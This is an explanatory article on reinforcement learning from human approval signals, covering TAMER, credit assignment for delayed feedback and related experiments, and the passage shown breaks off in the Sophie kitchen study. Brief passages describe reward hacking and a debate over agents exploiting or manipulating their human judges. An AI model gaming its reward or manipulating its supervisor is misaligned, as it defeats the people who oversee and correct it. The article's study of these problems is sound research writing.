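# Learning reward from human approval of actions in reinforcement learning

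## What does it mean to learn reward from approval of actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number, and a programmer usually writes the rule that produces it, such as one point for winning a game and a penalty for hitting a wall. When an agent learns from approval, feedback from a person, the supervisor, replaces this rule. The supervisor watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval of its actions by pressing a key, saying "good" or clicking a thumbs-down. The agent has to work out from these signals how to behave.

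The method resembles animal training and borrows some of its vocabulary. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) uses "shaping" in the animal trainer's sense of rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to the target. It describes robot dogs and simulated dogs that learned tricks through clicker training in 2002, and Cobot, a software agent that adapted its social behaviour to rewards from the people it met in a virtual world. TAMER, a framework from the University of Texas at Austin, predicts how much approval each available action would earn and takes the action with the highest prediction. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first methods to resemble those that now train language models. *WildReward* (2026) extracts approval from the replies that users type to a chatbot.

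### States, rewards and values

Most of this work describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

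A Markov decision process is written as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. A state-action pair is one state together with one action in it. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

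The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can the robot picks up two steps from now counts for 0.81. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. A myopic can-collecting robot would never go home to recharge, since the trip earns no reward and even waiting occasionally yields a can. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones.

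Return also gives a way to say how good a state or an action is. The value of a state, V, is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy from then on. The value of an action, Q, is the same average for an agent that first takes that action and only then goes back to its policy:

Vπ(s) = E[G | s]

Qπ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] = E[r₀ + γVπ(s′)]

The last expression breaks the value of an action into the reward it brings now and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Subtracting one quantity from the other gives the advantage of an action:

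Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines advantage as how much better an action is than one drawn at random from the agent's policy.

These numbers are easy to check in a small grid world from Sutton and Barto. An agent moves around 25 cells, choosing north, south, east or west at random, with γ = 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. One cell gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a spot where it will probably bump into the edge, so the value of that cell is only 8.8. The centre cell has a value of 0.7, the cell north of it 2.3 and the cell south of it −0.4. A step north from the centre gives no immediate reward, so its Q is 0.9 × 2.3, or about 2.1, and its advantage is about 1.4. A step south has an advantage of roughly −1.

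Advantage depends on the policy. If the agent always went north from the centre, Vπ there would equal Qπ for going north, so the advantage of going north would be zero no matter how good the step was.

### From a key press to a change in behaviour

Learning from approval starts with a decision process that lacks a reward function. Knox and colleagues write this as MDP\R. A supervisor's signals take the place of the missing function. After each action, the supervisor, who can see what the agent did and in what situation, gives a positive signal, a negative one or none. Software turns the signal into a number, say +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and the agent adjusts itself before acting again.

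The interface can be as simple as "+" and "-" buttons, which a user can click without any training. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the method's popularity partly to this simplicity. Other interfaces allow finer distinctions. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog using a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. With either interface, the supervisor does not need to explain what went wrong or what the agent should have done.

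Methods differ most in how the agent learns from the supervisor's feedback. It can treat the feedback as ordinary numerical reward and maximise the sum. It can fit an approval model, which predicts how much approval an action would get in a given state, and use it to choose actions. Or it can change its policy directly to make approved actions more probable. The same feedback can lead to quite different behaviour under these three methods. For example, maximising the sum has often produced positive circuits, loops of behaviour in which the agent keeps collecting approval without finishing the task.

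### Why not write the reward down?

The reward for chess is easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Most tasks are harder. A robot that scrambles an egg or cleans a table would need a reward computed from its sensor readings, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is unclear how to construct one. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) imagine a household robot in a new home that has to learn where its owners keep things and which of its habits they dislike. No manufacturer could have written those preferences down in advance. Metz and colleagues argue that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem.

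A reward that only roughly approximates the programmer's goal is risky, because the agent maximises the reward as written. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Getting high reward through behaviour that the designer does not want is called reward hacking. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) still gives the difficulty of designing rewards as the reason for learning them from people.

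Showing the agent what to do is sometimes no easier. Few people can fly a helicopter, even in simulation, and nobody can easily steer a robot with many joints and a non-human body through a backflip. Plenty of people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, though. Knox and colleagues also point out that people can critique a task without being experts at it.

Kaufmann and colleagues consider it usually impractical for a person to reward each action directly, because the work is heavy, learning has to wait for the person, and consistent numbers are hard to give. Christiano and colleagues add that some agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. These objections are strong if a supervisor must rate every action for as long as the agent learns, but weaker if the agent learns a model of the supervisor's approval, which can supply ratings when the supervisor is away. This is why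 so much of the field studies how to learn reward from approval instead of relying only on direct ratings.

A second worry, which is harder to answer, is that replacing the programmer's formula with a supervisor's opinion removes one source of error but introduces another, because people make mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether agents will learn to exploit errors in human judgement or to manipulate the person who judges them.

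### Approval and other kinds of feedback

Approval of actions is a rating of a single state-action pair. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a number that a person gives to one target, such as a stretch of behaviour. A person can also guide an agent through demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the agent copies the performance or infers a reward from it. In a correction, the person supplies a better version of something the agent did, for instance by pushing a robot into the right position. In a comparison, the person watches two whole behaviours and picks the better one without scoring either.

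Many papers call approval "critique" or "evaluative feedback", but *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) counts comparisons as evaluative feedback too. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" could cover everything in the last paragraph, but it often means comparisons alone.

A demonstration covers only the situations that the demonstrator encounters, so it gives little guidance to an agent that makes a mistake and ends up in an unfamiliar state. A supervisor who sees the mistake can mark it. Comparisons have some advantages over approval. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores. Each clip in a pair also serves as a standard for judging the other, whereas a supervisor who marks single actions has to stay consistent without such a reference.

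When a person judges one clip better than another, the judgement doesn't show which moment decided it. Working out which earlier actions a signal refers to, and how much each contributed, is called the credit assignment problem. Approval of single steps makes this problem smaller, but the supervisor has to make many more judgements.

### The corridor, and a difficulty

A small task shows how approval works as reward. A robot stands in a row of cells, with a goal in the rightmost cell. It has two actions, moving one cell left or one cell right. The attempt ends when it reaches the goal. The supervisor wants it to get there, so she gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. The robot receives no other reward.

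Each of this supervisor's signals depends only on the action she has just seen. Real approval seldom works this way, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject. The agent has to attach a judgement to one action in one state, but the reasons for the judgement may lie in the past, in the future or in the agent's usual behaviour.

The signal refers to a past action because people take time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and the signal about it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the robot in their tests made a decision every 33 milliseconds. By the time the supervisor presses a key, the robot has made several decisions since the one the supervisor liked or disliked.

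A person's approval of an action can depend on what they expect to happen later. A checkers player may disapprove of a move that loses no pieces because she can see that it will lose the game. Knox and colleagues also describe an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. She objects to what she expects the dog to do next, not to the staring.

The agent's usual behaviour matters because trainers raise their standards as it improves. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall will at first reward it for walking up to the wall, but will later withhold the reward for the same walk because the dog can do better. People treat artificial learners in the same way. In the virtual-dog experiment, people on average rated the same step positively if the dog had behaved badly before, and negatively if it had behaved acceptably or well. A reward function R(s, a, s′) does not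 take the agent's past behaviour as an input. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats such feedback as mathematically distinct from reward and closer to an advantage.

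## How does an agent build a reward model from "good" and "bad" signals?

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) fits its approval model by treating a supervisor's key presses as labelled examples. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, first tried this on Tetris. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, generalized the method to also handle tasks too fast for a person to judge one action at a time.

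Knox and Stone's approach assumes that a supervisor who signals "bad" has already considered where the action leads. If so, the agent doesn't need to add up future approval (it can set the discount factor γ to 0) and only has to find the action the supervisor would like best now. It can then learn what she likes through ordinary supervised learning, by fitting a function to labelled data.

### The approval model and its update

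The function to learn is H(s, a), the approval that the supervisor would give to action a in state s. H exists only in her head, so the approval model is an approximation, Ĥ(s, a), built from the signals the agent receives. At every time step the 2009 algorithm runs through the same loop:

1. Read h, the approval that has arrived since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, compute the prediction error for the last state-action pair: error = h − Ĥ(s, a).
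3. Adjust Ĥ so that the error would be smaller next time.
4. Observe the new state, compute Ĥ for every available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.

Knox and Stone used a linear model, a weighted sum of numerical features:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the size of its feature, with α setting how far each update goes:

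wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall onto a stack, and a row disappears when blocks fill it. The agent chooses where each piece will land. It describes the board with 22 features, including the heights of the ten columns and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. It describes each placement by how much it would change each feature.

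To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the model has only two features, the change in the number of holes and the change in the height of the tallest column. Both weights start at 0, and α = 0.1. Placement A would make two holes and raise the tallest column by one. Placement B would make no holes and raise it by two. The model predicts 0 for both, so the agent chooses at random and picks A. The supervisor presses the "bad" key, so h = −1.

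error = −1 − 0 = −1

w(holes) = 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2

w(height) = 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1

The prediction for A is now (−0.2 × 2) + (−0.1 × 1) = −0.5, and for B it is −0.2. If the agent faces the same choice again, it takes B. The single press has also changed the predictions for placements the agent has never tried. For example, a placement that makes three holes and doesn't change the height now scores −0.6.

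Suppose the supervisor then praises B with +1. The error is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2, and the weight on height goes from −0.1 to +0.14, as if tall stacks were good. Height gets all the credit because it is the only feature that B changed. The agent needs further signals to correct this weight.

The predictions don't need to match the supervisor's numbers exactly, and with small update steps and a short training session they usually won't. The agent only compares predictions within a state, so it behaves correctly as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H. Small, incremental updates also have the advantage of giving recent signals more weight than old ones. Knox and Stone expected this to matter because supervisors raise their standards as an agent improves.

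### What silence means

Once the agent has a usable model, it can act without the supervisor. Most of the people who trained Tetris agents stopped giving signals by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. The agents then kept playing using the models they already had.

This makes the meaning of a missing signal important. The 2009 algorithm skips the update when h = 0, because the supervisor may have looked away or left satisfied. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a later version in which the agent stores every step with a label of 0, adds any signal that arrives in time, and then updates the model with that step whether or not a signal came. Silence therefore counts as zero approval, between praise and criticism. For the Mountain Car models in the same paper, however, Knox and Stone kept the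 old rule and updated only when a signal came.

Skipping steps that get no feedback and labeling them zero suit different supervisors. If a supervisor praises good actions and ignores bad ones, an agent that skips silent steps learns nothing from its bad actions, and a bad action that resembles a praised one can keep a high predicted reward indefinitely. Labeling silent steps zero corrects this. But if the supervisor leaves the room, the agent keeps taking the actions she praised and records a zero each time, which gradually lowers their predicted reward. Knox, Stone and Breazeal avoid this problem in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* with a button on the supervisor's remote control that stops the learning while the robot keeps acting on what it has learned.

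Many people praise correct actions and otherwise stay silent. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues had participants train a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from the edges of the screen. After each move, the participant could reward, punish or do nothing. The first two studies recruited partly from dog-training groups. In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded correct moves and didn't respond to wrong ones, while in 93 they usually responded to both. In only 6 sessions, they punished mistakes and stayed silent about correct moves, so silence meant approval. In another 3, they gave few rewards or punishments.

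The results were quite different in a third study, with paid online workers, who responded to correct and incorrect moves alike in 446 of 519 sessions. They could earn a bonus if the agent learned well, which may have encouraged them to respond more. An agent can learn a lot from the silence of a dog trainer who believes in rewards, but someone who normally comments on everything may be silent only because she missed a move. Loftin and colleagues conclude that an agent should work out its supervisor's strategy before it interprets her silence.

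### Why the agent explores without trying to

Reinforcement learning agents usually act at random now and then to avoid getting stuck on the first thing that works. Knox and Stone found that their agents could always take the action with the highest prediction in both Tetris and Mountain Car, because the supervisor's disapproval led them to try other actions. She keeps disapproving of an unwanted action until its prediction falls below another action's, which took one press in the worked example, and the agent then switches.

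This requires a supervisor who knows that a better action is available. If she is content with a mediocre action, the agent continues to predict the highest reward for it and doesn't try an excellent action that never occurred to her. Knox and Stone accept that an agent needs another way to explore in such cases.

Disapproval can also affect an agent too strongly. Knox, Stone and Breazeal worried that one or two harsh signals early on would permanently stop their robot from choosing an action. Their model predicted approval by averaging the labels of similar past situations, and they shrank each label towards zero the less its situation resembled the present one. Disapproval of a left turn in one place therefore had little effect on left turns elsewhere.

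### The experiments: Tetris, Mountain Car and a robot

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. They watched the game on a screen and had two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Nobody told them how the agent learned or which features it used. Each person practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. They compared the results with figures for agents that had learned from the game's score:

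| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The bottom two methods are forms of policy search. They play many games with different sets of weights and keep the sets that score well, without predicting the value of individual moves. They learn nothing useful in the first hundred games or more, but end up thousands of times better than TAMER.

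The lead in game 3 is real but slightly overstated, because the table counts only the games the agent played. It leaves out the two practice runs and the supervisor's prior knowledge of Tetris. This count is fair if avoiding the agent's mistakes matters much more than saving a person's time.

The TAMER agents stopped improving at a low level of play, even though similar features and a linear function had been enough for some of the best Tetris players. Knox and Stone blamed the incremental updates with a constant α, since other algorithms that update this way also do badly at Tetris. They also suggested that a linear function might be able to express a very good policy but be too simple to model a person's approval. They did not test either explanation.

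Mountain Car is a simpler task with shorter time steps. A car in a valley between two steep hills has to reach the top of one. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build momentum. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to judge single actions, so the algorithm divides each signal among the actions taken in the preceding fraction of a second. The task's own reward is −1 per time step until the car reaches the top. Knox and Stone used this reward only to score the TAMER agents, which never received it.

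Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of twenty attempts each, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared these TAMER agents with two agents that used Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from the task's reward. They tuned one Sarsa agent to collect as much reward as possible over the first 3 attempts and the other over the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the agent tuned for 3 attempts throughout. They beat the agent tuned for 20 attempts for the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents needed less total time than either Sarsa agent.

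Results depended on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while agents taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt Sarsa agent. Programming skill seems to have mattered little, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, though four people are too few to settle that. The comparison also somewhat favored Sarsa, because Knox and Stone had searched through many parameter settings for it and did not count those trials.

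Both experiments suggest that human approval gets an agent to decent behaviour very quickly, but they give no reason to expect the best final performance. With many more attempts, well-tuned agents that learn from the task's reward tend to overtake those trained on approval.

Approval also lets the supervisor change what the agent is supposed to do, an advantage that a score cannot capture. Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a wheeled robot, Nexi, five behaviours with the same algorithm. Nexi sensed where a movable object was and could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Knox held a remote control with buttons for +1 and −1. He taught the robot to go up to the object, to stop at a conversational distance from it, to look away from it, to swing from side to side when it was out of reach, and to move as if a magnet were pushing it from behind. The first behaviour took 27.3 minutes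 of active training, and the other four took 4.7 to 9.5 minutes each.

Most of the failed sessions happened because the trainer, Knox, was wrong about what the robot registered. When the cameras lost track of the object, the robot kept acting on the object's last known position, and Knox judged it as if it were responding to the actual position. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved this. Knox had designed the system and was the only trainer, so the training times are weak evidence of how a newcomer would do.

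### Combining approval with a task reward

If approval is quick but imperfect and the task's reward is slow but correct, it makes sense to use both. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine them. They used two finished approval models from the Mountain Car study, one from a middling trainer and one from the best, each to help a Sarsa agent through 500 attempts. They repeated every combination at least 30 times. Q below is Sarsa's own estimate of an action's value.

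| How the approval model helps Sarsa | Total reward over 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1. Add Ĥ to the task's reward | Better than Sarsa alone |
| 2. Give Ĥ to Sarsa as an extra feature | Worse than Sarsa alone |
| 3. Train Q to match Ĥ before learning starts | Small, inconsistent gain |
| 4. Add Ĥ to Q when choosing and when learning | Better than Sarsa alone |
| 5. Add "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | Much worse with the middling trainer's model, better with the best trainer's |
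| 6. Add Ĥ to Q only when choosing | Best of the eight |
| 7. Let TAMER choose the action some of the time | Second best |
| 8. Reward moves into states where Ĥ is high | Little effect |

The winning method chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + weight × Ĥ(s, a)

and multiplies the weight by 0.98 after each attempt. After 100 attempts the approval model has about 13% of its original influence, and by the end it has practically none. The supervisor steers the agent towards promising behaviour, and Sarsa learns from the task's reward how good that behaviour really is. If the supervisor was wrong about something, the error fades.

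Methods 2, 3 and 5 all alter Sarsa's learning model before learning starts, and they did poorly. Knox and Stone suspected that parameters tuned for the original model no longer suited the altered one. Method 8 also did poorly. It uses only how good a state is and ignores how actions compare, which suggests that people's signals mainly show which action is better in a given state.

The gains depended on the initial value of Q. Sarsa alone did best when Q started at 0. No attempt can earn a total reward above 0, so an action's Q value falls once the agent has tried it, and the agent moves on to the others. With an approval model added, the agent tries the approved actions first, so their values are the first to fall. Nearly all the combinations therefore worked better when Q started at about −120, roughly what a good policy earns from a bad starting position.

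Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested methods 1, 4, 6 and 7 on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Methods 6 and 7, which affect only the choice of action, again performed best. Method 1, which adds approval to the reward, made no significant difference on the pole task even at its best setting, although it is the combination researchers propose most often. An earlier system by Thomaz and Breazeal also added approval to the reward, in a virtual kitchen, but used the raw signals instead of a model's predictions.

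In the 2012 paper, the supervisor could also step in while Sarsa was learning. The approval model's influence rose in situations resembling those she had recently judged and decayed elsewhere. Both methods again did better than Sarsa alone, but each condition had only three training runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the two researchers did the training. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023) describes TAMER alongside policy shaping, another way to combine human feedback with the task's reward. In policy shaping, people mark a robot's behaviour as correct or incorrect, and these marks adjust a policy that the robot learns from the task's reward.

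### Turning other signals into numbers

TAMER needs numerical feedback, but two keys worth +1 and −1 provide only two values. Supervisors can express other values by pressing faster. In the 2014 experiments, Knox and Stone told participants that pressing faster made the feedback stronger, so two quick presses on "good" could give a single action a label near 2. A slider, like the one MacGlashan and colleagues used, lets the supervisor choose the strength in one movement.

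Words are harder to convert into rewards. Software can recognise "yes" and "no" and look up a value for each, and Knox and colleagues cite a 2010 system by Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda for training a robot by voice. Loftin and colleagues object that any such assignment of values is arbitrary, and the choice can change what the agent does even when the supervisor's feedback stays the same. Suppose one action receives "good" half the time and "bad" the other half, while a second action always receives "ok". If "ok" is +1, "bad" is −1 and "good" is +2, the first action averages 0.5 and the agent prefers the second. If "good" is +17 instead, the first action averages 8 and the agent prefers it.

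Some researchers avoid asking the supervisor for deliberate signals. The EMPATHIC framework (Cui et al., 2021) learns from people's facial reactions as they watch an agent. A model learns to map those reactions to task events, such as gains and losses of reward, and its output serves as feedback. This takes no effort from the people watching, but their expressions may have nothing to do with the agent.

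Brain activity offers a similar source. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response, the error-related potential. Earlier systems mostly used it as an alarm that either went off or didn't, which *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) criticises for wasting information. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, keeps the decoder's uncertainty instead. A neural network estimates the probability p that a stretch of brain signal contains an error response, and the agent receives

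reward = 1 − p

on top of the task's own reward. If the decoder is 80% sure that the person saw a mistake, the reward is 0.2. This number is never negative, so an arm that does nothing wrong and nothing useful still collects it. The task's reward has to supply the goal.

Kim tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and place it elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. One set of agents received a sparse reward, based only on finishing the task and on collisions. Another received a dense reward, which also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. A third received the sparse reward plus the brain-derived one. Each agent trained for 150 episodes of 1,000 steps, and Kim repeated the training five times for each of 12 people's brain recordings.

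In the last third of training, agents succeeded 0% of the time with the sparse reward, 39% with brain feedback and 54% with the dense reward. Kim calls the brain-feedback and dense-reward results comparable. Results varied so much between runs (by about 39 and 45 percentage points) that the gap could equally be noise or a real difference. The decoder was right about 70 to 90% of the time for most people, so imperfect decoding evidently doesn't prevent learning.

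The larger reservation is that nobody watched this arm. Kim trained the agent by replaying recordings from an older dataset, in which 12 people had watched a real robot make mistakes, so the recording paired with each movement did not reflect anyone's judgement of that movement. The experiment shows that an agent can learn through a noisy decoder, but only a live test can show whether a person's brain would respond to this arm's mistakes for hours on end.

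The weight given to the brain signal also affected the results. Kim tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest gave the fastest learning and the best final returns. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also varied the weight, for a seven-jointed arm reaching past obstacles. Brain feedback sped up learning, and at some weights the arm succeeded more often than with a sparse reward alone. The best weight sped up learning for every participant, so a designer may not need to retune it for each new person. Both studies add the signal to the task's reward, a method that did not help Knox and Stone's pole-balancing agent. Neither compares this with using the signal only to guide the choice of action.

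## Why is it hard to tie an approval to one action in one state?

Each of a TAMER agent's labelled examples needs a state, an action and an approval, but the supervisor supplies only the approval, so software has to find the matching state and action. Researchers can handle the delay in her signals reasonably well with simple probabilistic methods. Working out what she meant is harder, because even when the delay is known exactly, a signal can be about a whole manoeuvre, its result or something the agent has not done yet.

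### Late signals

A reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds hardly matters in Tetris, because the agent places less than one piece per second and a key press almost always refers to the last placement. But according to Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010), the delay is a serious problem in Mountain Car, where the car acts about seven times a second.

People also react more slowly when the judgement is harder. Knox and Stone's 2009 delay model drew on measurements from 1984 by the psychologist William Hockley, who timed people searching for items in a display. Even the fastest answers came later when the display held more items. A supervisor watching a cluttered scene will probably respond later than one watching a single car.

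*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* lists three ways to handle the delay in a supervisor's feedback. The most common is to fix how many past steps a signal covers. Another is to use a probability distribution over the delay. The third is to pause the agent after every step until the supervisor answers. Pausing removes the timing problem completely, but it makes training very slow and is impossible in some tasks, such as flying a real helicopter. Slowing down a simulation is possible, though it may change the character of the task. Some agents instead ask for feedback in particular states, which makes clear which state the answer is about but interrupts the supervisor.

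### Dividing one signal among several steps

Knox and Stone took the probabilistic route. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an event and the signal about it. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

Each step's share is the probability that the supervisor was reacting to something that happened during that step, and the shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that people cannot respond faster than that.

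For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that window and zero outside it. With steps of 0.15 seconds and a key press at the end of a step, the five most recent steps get these shares:

| Step, newest first | Time before the key press | Part inside the window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
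| 1 | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 0.75 s | none | 0 |

The newest step gets no credit, although a naive program would give it all the credit. The shares also depend on exactly when the press occurs. If it came 0.05 seconds into a new step, the shares would be 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

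The agent then compares the signal h with a blend of its predictions for these steps:

error = h − (c₁Ĥ₁ + c₂Ĥ₂ + …)

The learner corrects its weights in proportion to this error and to each step's share. Suppose every prediction is 0 and the supervisor presses "bad" because of step 4 alone. Step 4 receives 37.5% of the correction, and the other 62.5% goes to two steps she had no objection to.

Misplaced blame often does little harm. An agent building up a car's momentum pushes the same way for many steps in a row, so most of it falls on the same action in nearly the same position. In other cases, a good action will sometimes occur near bad ones and sometimes near other good ones, so the errors in its feedback tend to cancel. But if two actions always occur together, the errors don't cancel, and the agent can't learn from any number of key presses which of the two the supervisor likes.

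### When a signal has more than one target

The formula assumes that each signal targets exactly one state-action pair. Knox and Stone wrote that this would undoubtedly be wrong at times, but they expected the effects to be small because the credit is spread over recent events. The assumption also doesn't fit their description of a supervisor, who may evaluate "an action or short sequence of actions".

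Their defence holds if the supervisor is reacting to two or three steps inside the window, because each step gets some credit, though the amount depends on timing and not on how much the step mattered. It fails if she is reacting to something older. The shares always add up to 1, so a complaint about a mistake made two seconds ago is assigned entirely to actions that had nothing to do with it.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, dropped the assumption. They expected each signal to apply to several recent pairs, and some pairs to get no signal at all. Their agent, which used a deep neural network to learn from the screen images of an Atari bowling game, gives each recent pair its own error and weights it by the same kind of integral:

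loss = c × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The two rules can disagree. Suppose one step has a share of 0.25 and a predicted approval of 4, the other steps in the window have predictions of 0, and a signal of +1 arrives. The blended prediction is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which matches the signal, so the 2009 algorithm leaves the model unchanged. Under this rule, one action can account for the whole signal. Deep TAMER treats the signal as a label for every step in the window and compares each step's prediction with +1 separately, so it lowers the 4 and raises the zeros.

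Warnell and colleagues also widened the window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. At Mountain Car's pace, that would cover about 25 steps, each with a share of around 0.04. A window this wide captures judgements about longer stretches of play, but it also spreads a judgement about a single moment over the steps around it. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent bowled better than people do. It is unclear how much the window contributed, because the network, its pre-training and the reuse of stored feedback were also new.

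The exact shape of the assumed delay distribution may not matter much. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a program in place of the supervisor, so the true delay was known. In an 8-by-8 maze, the program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Its signal came in the same step 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The learning agents used an incorrect distribution in which all three delays were equally likely.

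An agent that simply added this feedback to the maze's own reward learned better than one that ignored the feedback, but only when there was no delay. DQN-TAMER, which spreads each signal over recent steps and uses the resulting approval model only to guide the choice of action, outperformed the other agents even though its delay model was wrong. Its advantage may not come only from how it handles delay, because it also uses the feedback differently, and adding feedback to the reward was already one of the weaker methods in Knox and Stone's experiments. Still, an agent evidently doesn't need to know its supervisor's reaction times precisely, at least when the delays are short, as they were here, and the simulated supervisor judges only whether the last move reduced the distance to the goal.

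Another simplification is to collect feedback continuously. In Zhang, Ji and colleagues' *GUIDE* (2024), 50 people hovered a mouse over a window to show how well an agent was doing at every moment. The software shifted the stream of ratings back by one constant delay for every person and task. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for continuous ratings, and point out that earlier studies disagree about how wide the time window for single signals should be. A constant shift spares the designer a lot of tuning, but it can't correct for a supervisor who takes longer over harder judgements or is thinking of an earlier or later action.

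### Praise for something that has not happened yet

The best evidence that people mean more by approval than "that last action was good" comes from a video game. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, which could be arranged in about 10,000 ways. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from rewards.

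At any moment, a participant could drag the mouse to send Sophie a number between −1 and 1. They could click on an object first to mark the message as being about that object. Participants were told they could use these messages to give feedback but not to tell Sophie what to do. Sophie's algorithm ignored the marks and treated every message as ordinary reward. The researchers used the marks only to see what people had in mind.

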